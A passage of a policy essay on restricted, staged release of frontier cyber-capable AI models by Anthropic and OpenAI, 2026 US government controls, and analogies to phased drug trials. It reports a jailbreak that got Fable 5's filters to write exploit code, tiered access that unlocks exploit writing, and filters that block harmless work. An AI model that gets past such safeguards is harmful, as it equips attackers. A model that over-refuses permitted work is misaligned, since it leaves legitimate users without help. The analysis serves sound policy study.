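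Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the filters were too broad, so it sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The earlier release therefore came at the expense of users whose harmless questions were also sent to that model. Anthropic later revised the biology filters, which substantially reduced false positives, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

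The company has repeated the design with versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the latest pair, which gives some idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and the difference comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss is small on average, but it can be large for someone who works on exactly the blocked subjects.

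Access to the Mythos models has meanwhile widened a lot. In October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels, each with its own set of relaxed safeguards:

- Defense Access is for work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malicious software. Individuals on ordinary paid plans can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits. Only organizations can apply, and they must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.
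- Specialized Access covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access. Anthropic bans some uses at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still have requests refused or blocked while the company adjusts its filters.

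In April, only about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model. By October, a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply for access, although with more safeguards than a power company's testers would face. This is staged release in the full sense, because the company kept admitting more people. It has also kept some limits in place through three generations of the model, and nothing suggests that it intends to offer everyone the unfiltered version.

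The Fable half of the pair tests the filters. Millions of ordinary requests show Anthropic where it is blocking harmless work, and the people affected have reason to complain. But anyone who gets a dangerous answer past the filters will keep quiet, so unless Anthropic monitors use closely, the evidence from a public release will tend to favor weaker filters.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

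OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organizations getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time.

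The program has always been more selective about its highest level of access. In April, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. The model is a version of OpenAI's main model trained to refuse less security work. Applicants may have to describe their security work and the systems they will use, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is not a very objective criterion.

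OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites, to show how the access levels differ. When a user requested an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but would not help run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing that and tested it on a local server.

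OpenAI reorganized these levels in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for teams whose authorized work includes attacking systems. OpenAI compared them on its internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator access.

| Access | Model | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
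| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, without those filters | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malicious software, checking repairs | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vulnerability research, proving that flaws are exploitable, penetration testing | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around the model but keeps the model's own training to refuse. On requests this dangerous, removing the filters made almost no difference. The 2 percent figure means that nearly all the added danger comes with the step from Blue to Red, so the vetting has to work at that step. Blue may still be useful, because most defensive work is much milder.

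To get either kind of access, individuals and organizations go through identity checks, sign legal statements about their work and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards add risks of misalignment as well as misuse, and recommends running them in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

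At first, approved users mostly got a model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI said in May that the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the full version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

Approval used to spare a security team some refusals, but it can now determine whether the team has one of the best tools in existence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and it developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the new model's hacking abilities "Critical" under its own safety framework, up from "High" for the previous version. It also trained the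 model to stay within the limits that researchers set, as described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

OpenAI's Trusted Access program is a lasting restriction, though it has been admitting more users. OpenAI expects to widen access further as it gets better at verifying people and detecting misuse, but each new model still goes first to a small group. The company also describes the program as a head start for defenders, and warns that they have less and less time before attackers use AI at scale.

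It is less clear how far the program is a trial. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, and Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI would then extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. This order gives OpenAI a chance to find faults while fewer people are using the model. But OpenAI announced the next group before it could have learned much from the first. The early release is a real trial only if some result could lead OpenAI to stop the expansion.

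## The case against letting gatekeepers choose the users

Every restricted-access program needs someone to decide who gets in. Critics object to anyone, even a well-intentioned company, having that power over a tool as useful as Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber. They expect gatekeepers to favor large, well-connected organizations and leave everyone else to face the same attackers with worse tools.

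Anthropic had a good reason to start Project Glasswing with companies like Apple and Microsoft, because a flaw in their software affects a huge number of people. Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity, which removes much of the commercial advantage for Apple but very little for a firm that sells security services. A start-up bidding against that firm has to do the same work with a weaker model. Companies can also come to value a restriction because it hinders competitors, as drug makers did when they used safety programs to deny competitors samples of their drugs.

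Small organizations get some protection indirectly. A rural hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but only after someone at the hospital installs the update. The hospital may also run old equipment and custom programs that no Glasswing partner will examine. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones almost as powerful. If that assumption is correct, withholding a model mostly restricts people who follow the rules.

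Poorer countries are likely to wait longest for access. The organizations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from more than fifteen countries, but a list of that size can still leave out most of the world. If a gatekeeper ranks applicants by how many people an attack on them could affect, a bank that serves an entire country of four million will rank low.

Restriction also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Independent researchers can test the public version of a model, but its filters block the abilities the company considers dangerous. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the seller and its invited partners. The company could present marketing as caution, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how well it works. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's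 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos." Sacks thought this had frightened officials but conceded that there was some truth in the claim, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

The accusation that Anthropic restricted access as a marketing tactic is probably half right. The company had commercial reasons to look both powerful and responsible, and by June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But the software flaws its model found were real, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, and Anthropic kept its best product from most paying customers for two months.

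### Preparing society for wide access

Some critics would put most of the effort into making society harder to harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that making good use of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic and less authoritarian than keeping advanced AI out of most hands for fear that it will help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons. An adaptation buffer is the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast).

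Suppose a company shows in January that its model can break into hospital software, and models that anyone can download are likely to match it a year later. A government that relies on nonproliferation would spend the year trying to stop downloadable models from gaining that ability. Under Toner's approach, it would spend the year getting hospitals to update their systems before those models catch up.

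*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. It points out that controlling who has AI gets harder as more companies learn to build it, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. It presents adaptation as a complement to such controls, so a supporter of adaptation can accept some limits on access.

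*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that keeping AI in a few hands creates risks of its own, because if thousands of products depend on the same model, one weakness in it exposes them all. Instead of restriction, the paper favors resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whoever has the technology.

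An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on extraordinary government intervention compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can look for. To control AI as tightly, a government would have to police files that people can copy.

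The case for resilience, like the case for giving defenders a head start, is weaker for biology than for software, although some biological defenses, such as screening DNA orders, work whichever model the attacker used. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter who liked their approach still thought society might soon need interim nonproliferation measures, such as Glasswing.

Toner's approach allows a developer to wait after training before releasing a model. A program like Glasswing can even be a way to use the buffer, if it is temporary and admits enough defenders. She disagrees with people who expect to keep the ability scarce.

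### Washington's interventions in June 2026

At first Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own users. But in April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Officials cited security. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that one of the newspaper's sources also worried that the extra users would take up computing power and hamper the government's own use of the model. The government was therefore judging other applicants while federal agencies were negotiating for their own access.

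On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other "trusted partners," and to choose those partners with the government. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license. He also told officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

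Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but told PBS News that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

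Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

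The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Later accounts gave two reasons. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, and officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Officials also worried about who already had Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described concern that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, had close links to China.

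These are different problems, and the directive was a poor fit for the first, because a trick that gets past the filters works for American criminals too. Export controls may simply have been the fastest legal tool the Commerce Department had.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, organized an open letter against the directive. Its nearly 150 signers, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, asked for an open and scientific way to assess such risks. Stamos reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no danger beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that almost no one working in cybersecurity thought the government's action had "any factual basis."

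Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described a more detailed test. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic and Stamos both had an interest in the outcome, but they have the better case on the jailbreak because they compared Fable 5 with the tools an attacker could already get. Their comparison does not address the concern about China.

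On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had previously had access through Glasswing. Partners abroad still had no access, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

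The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for a limited preview and that it had told officials who was taking part. But according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. It also had its own reasons for caution. Sol had not crossed OpenAI's highest risk threshold for hacking, but the company acknowledged that tests can't capture every way people might use a model.

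| Restriction | Began | Ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 switched off for everyone | June 12 | July 1 | Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter and promised closer cooperation |
| Mythos 5 switched off for everyone | June 12 | June 26 for listed US institutions | Commerce approved the list, then dropped the license requirement on June 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 customers | June 26 | July 9 | The administration approved a broad release |

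Not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access when the legal controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, and Quartz (2026) reported on July 9 that only a narrow group of American organizations could use the model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick had also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

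The episode had a lasting downside for ordinary users. Anthropic's new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. If eight other models could do the same thing, programmers gave up some convenience for very little security.

### Confusion over the trusted partners

OpenAI had accepted government approval of its customers as a short-term step. On July 17, eight days after Sol's general release, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use new models from both companies. Under the Gold Eagle program, a central government body would approve partners before any launch, according to Quartz (2026). The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

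Officials met an August 1 deadline to finish the framework required by Trump's order and went through it with selected companies on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define either. It was also unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether any foreign government could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership could be among the most sought after in corporate America.

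In a post on X quoted by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's framework for evaluating AI models "baffling". In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies because officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

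This secrecy hurts some small companies more than others. Open-source developers lose little by not seeing rules that exempt their models. A young company building a closed model loses more, because it can't plan for a review whose terms only its larger rivals know. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also advised clients that companies that take part early may get to shape the networks of trusted partners. A security firm that wants to use the models doesn't know what would qualify it for access.

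### Could better rules make gatekeeping fair?

Supporters of restricted access can answer that these are faults of badly run programs. Gatekeepers could start by publishing their criteria. Applicants would then know what to prepare, and outsiders could notice if a gatekeeper admitted a large company and refused a similar small one. Officials have a reason to keep their hacking tests classified, since the details might help attackers or let developers train models to pass, but that reason doesn't apply to the qualifications for a trusted partner. The order did not classify the framework, but when asked about it, a White House official said only that the government did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

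Criteria would also help in deciding when to cut off a model. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure. The proposal is useful, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so organizations that already have access are writing a standard that later entrants may have to meet.

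Appeals could correct individual mistakes. Trump's order gives nobody an enforceable right against the government, which is standard in executive orders but leaves a rejected applicant with little recourse. For its "appeal" in June, Anthropic sent a co-founder to meet Lutnick and other senior officials. A security firm with a dozen employees can't do that, so it would need written reasons, a deadline, and a second reviewer who had no part in the first decision. Appeals would still help only those who apply, and a hospital with no security staff probably won't apply.

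An independent allocator is the most appealing remedy but the hardest to create. A developer has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers, and a government may have one too. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company was discussing a possible government equity stake while officials in the same administration were reviewing its model for release. The natural candidate for allocator is the Commerce Department's testing center, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, however, officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A credible allocator would need its own budget, no stake in the developers, and protection from whoever is in office.

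Researcher access is easier to arrange. A developer could give vetted academics monitored access to the less restricted version and guarantee their right to publish unfavorable results. Anthropic has invited outsiders to submit ways around Fable 5's filters, but this doesn't test the claims about the unfiltered model. Researchers also need to know how the government uses their findings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the secret framework left researchers and US allies uncertain.

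Supporters also reply that a short, narrow restriction is the least burdensome form of caution. GPT-5.6 Sol is their best example. Most customers waited 13 days for it and could use older models meanwhile, a minor inconvenience if the restriction had a real chance of preventing serious attacks. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

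Fable 5 shows that a restriction can spread beyond the people it targets. The directive covered foreign nationals, but within hours every customer had lost access, because nobody had a practical way to separate foreigners from Americans. Short restrictions also add up. If a company launches a major model every three months and trusted partners get each one a month early, those partners have better tools than their competitors a third of the time. Trump's order caps the government's early access at 30 days but sets no limit on the partners' head start.

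A restriction does little harm only if it has a fixed end date, covers a specific ability that attackers can't easily get elsewhere, and lets people keep using the rest of the model. By this standard, Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 were a better choice than the government's shutdown of the model, despite the filters' false alarms.

### Evidence that would favor each side

Comparisons like Anthropic's test of the Amazon technique are the most useful evidence, and outsiders should repeat them with access to the full report. Restriction mainly hurts defenders if cheap, widely available models can do what a gatekeeper is withholding. The gatekeeper's case is much stronger if only the restricted model can do it and attackers have tried to gain access.

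A developer could help resolve the dispute over fairness by publishing how many organizations applied for access, how many it refused, how long they waited, and how the results varied by organization size and country. High refusal rates for legitimate small firms would support the critics, as would break-ins at excluded organizations through flaws that the restricted model readily finds. Supporters could cite applicants whom vetting exposed as criminals, or approved users whom monitoring caught before they did damage.

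The resilience argument depends on how quickly hospitals and utilities can repair serious flaws after learning about them. If they can repair most of them within weeks, wide access soon after a short warning looks reasonable. If repairs take years, early release gives attackers many unrepaired systems to target, but a brief restriction won't protect those systems either.

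## What phased drug trials teach

A drug company has to predict harm and stage access for the same product. It needs laboratory and animal evidence before anyone takes a new drug, and it must then test the drug on small groups before selling it widely. Researchers have decades of records of this process, including cases where the prediction was wrong and cases where harm appeared only years after approval.

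### From animals to the market

Researchers first test a drug on cells and animals, looking for toxic effects and estimating how much a person could safely take. In the United States, the company then sends the animal results, manufacturing details and study plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency has 30 days to review them. It can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Holds are rare, and one reason for them is that volunteers would face an unreasonable risk.

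The company therefore relies on a prediction when it gives the first human dose. It then runs trials in phases, each designed to answer a different question and usually involving more people than the last.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
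| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects in patients? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| 4 | What else appears after approval? | Several thousand patients | Varies | Already on sale |

Multiplied together, these shares mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Many of the others fail because they don't work, not because they are dangerous. Still, companies and regulators clearly do stop drugs at these stages.

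Several parties can stop a drug trial. The company can end it at any time, and the FDA can impose a hold. Large trials often also have a data safety monitoring board, a group of experts who examine the results while the trial is running. The trial plan also contains stopping rules. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, researchers testing healthy volunteers should stop dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused. They should also stop if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous reactions.

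A company normally needs data from two large controlled trials to apply for FDA approval. The FDA keeps monitoring the drug after approval. It can add warnings or use a safety program called a REMS to restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives the drug.

### Six volunteers in London

Prediction and staging both failed in the 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells called T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher than the one planned for people. On March 13, a contract research company in London gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others.

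*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions were ten minutes apart, but the first symptom, a severe headache, took about an hour to appear. By the time the first man's reaction could have warned the staff, they had given the drug to nearly all the others. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Under the trial plan, blood samples went to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, so the doctors didn't have the results while the men were getting worse.

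People involved in the trial had foreseen the danger. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a response to the ethics committee, on the company's letterhead, in which the risk of a cytokine release syndrome, a flood of immune signals, was "considered to be low" but not zero. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the short gaps between volunteers. The researchers had worked out a cautious dose from monkeys, which couldn't have the reaction because, as scientists later found, some of their immune cells lack the molecule that the antibody acts on.

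Staging limited the number of victims to six, and waiting a day between the first man and the second would probably have limited it to one. In its interim advice, a British expert group wanted researchers to give the first dose of such drugs to one person and then wait (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

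The EMA now expects researchers to start each group with one person on the drug, or with one on the drug and one on a placebo, and to review what happened before treating the rest. They also have to review each group's results before starting the next. A trial plan may let them extend that review if something unexpected comes up, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it.

Disasters like this are rare. RAPS (2016), a news service for regulatory professionals, reported that researchers in the European Union had run about 14,700 Phase 1 trials on 305,000 people since 2005, with two severe incidents. The first was the London trial. The second was a French trial almost ten years later, in January 2016, that left one person dead and five in the hospital.

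### What a clean trial proves

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in a Phase 3 trial and none of them has liver failure. The drug may still cause liver failure, but too rarely to have shown up in the trial. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how common it could be.

Let *p* be the chance of liver failure for any one patient. If the patients are independent of each other, the chance that all *n* of them escape it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a trial would come out clean only 5 percent of the time:

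(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 3,000 patients, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, up to 2,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of this size would have no cases about 74 percent of the time. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients with no cases.

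Drug regulators use this calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups, where the upper bound on risk is often much higher. If 300 of the 3,000 patients were over 75, the bound for that group is 1 in 100.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no cases to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. With 1,000 patients followed for six months, the bound is about 1 in 333 and applies only to those six months.

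### Five years of Vioxx

The rule of three doesn't help when a drug raises the rate of a common illness, because some patients would have had the illness anyway. Researchers then need a similar group of people who didn't take the drug to compare with.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a fast review, because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than an existing painkiller. About 5,000 patients had taken it by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, an FDA official told the Senate (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). A scientist in the FDA's drug safety office disagreed at the same hearing, saying that a Merck study from before the approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of a heart attack (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

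After approval, Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx. But the trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients in pain. Vioxx could therefore have caused heart attacks, or naproxen could have prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation. Researchers who studied medical records got conflicting answers, partly because they had to separate the drug's effect from those of smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes.

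A trial meant to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck randomly assigned 2,586 patients to Vioxx or a placebo. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues counted 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or similar clotting events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. After adjusting for how long each patient was followed, they found that the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx. The two groups had similar rates of these events for the first 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

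The difference was 0.72 extra events for every 100 patients treated for a year. A doctor with 100 such patients would not have noticed it, but among a million people it would mean about 7,200 extra events a year. Graham estimated a total of 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States. A study he ran with the health provider Kaiser Permanente gave a more conservative estimate of nearly 28,000.

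Mass use of Vioxx multiplied the harm but didn't settle the argument over the drug's safety. A trial about half the size of the group studied before approval settled it, because the trial had a placebo group and ran long enough. Similarly, an AI developer may learn less from a million early users with no comparison group than from a few thousand in a controlled experiment.

The FDA's two witnesses also disagreed about how well the agency had responded. Kweder credited it with insisting that Merck monitor heart problems in its later trials. Graham said that eight days before the withdrawal, senior managers still saw no safety issue. He blamed the FDA for letting the office that had approved a drug also decide whether to act against it, and for treating a drug as safe until somebody was 95 percent certain that it wasn't. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA did ask for the right evidence,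 but once Vioxx was on sale, the burden of proof had moved from the company to its critics.

### Approval before the evidence is complete

Late safety findings are common even for ordinary drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 percent) had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

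Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons, and doctors can usually keep using a drug, with more care, after a new warning. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The 4.2-year figure is more worrying for anyone hoping to learn quickly from a release.

Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval. Under this scheme, the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit in a serious disease, such as a shrinking tumor, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. People who might die waiting get the drug sooner, but they and their doctors know less about it because, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, faster approvals often rest on fewer and shorter trials.

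*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA had converted 33 of them to traditional approval, 11 had left the market, and 8 still had accelerated approval. The agency had taken later safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding warnings.

The promised trials often run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of them had missed an original completion date. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor may not want to join a trial that could assign them something else. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

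### How models differ from drugs

Approval regulation for AI would borrow much of this system. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several ways in which such regulation fits AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some of the harms, and harms may spread from one place to another. Many companies and people also help build and adapt an AI system.

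An AI model is harder to define than a drug, partly because it has no fixed dose. Each man in the London trial of TGN1412 got 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so everyone knew what the trial had tested. A model's strength depends on the supporting software and computing time that a user adds, and these keep improving after launch. Models are also replaced quickly. The Vioxx that patients took in 2004 was the same drug that the FDA had approved in 1999, so the old evidence still applied. OpenAI, by contrast, went from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber between April and November 2026. If a harm took 18 months to appear, several models would have been replaced by then, and the developer would have to guess how much the evidence about one applied to the next.

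The rule of three assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. One person's liver failure doesn't make the next person's more likely, but a jailbreak posted online can work for every user within hours. Months without an incident would then be very weak evidence about the next day's risk.

Attackers make this worse because they look for whatever does the most damage and, unlike a disease, can read the trial report and change their behavior to get around the safeguards. If a thousand honest security workers use a model without incident, the developer learns something about accidents but can't use their record to estimate what a criminal would do.

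A drug company can also recall its stock, and patients can stop taking their pills. Merck could end new exposure to Vioxx within days, although it couldn't undo the heart attacks. A developer can similarly shut off access to a hosted model, but it can't recall copied weights or a rival model trained on the hosted model's answers.

Consent is another weak point. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the risk, and the Royal Statistical Society's working party still thought that researchers should insure them all and tell them every detail of the trial design except who gets the placebo. Most people whom a model could harm never get to choose whether to take the risk. Insurance is worth having because it could compensate them afterwards, but it doesn't replace their consent.

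Staged releases of AI models can use control groups, as drug trials do. A developer can give a new model to a random 1 percent of its customers and compare their error rates with everyone else's. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview on virus protocols also compared people using different tools. But a developer can't randomly assign criminals to a new or old model and count the break-ins. Serious attacks are also rare, and most of their victims are outside the experiment.

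### Practices that carry over

Drug trials differ most from staged AI release when the risk is deliberate misuse. They are a better guide to accidents and to faults that appear during ordinary work, where users have no reason to hide what went wrong.

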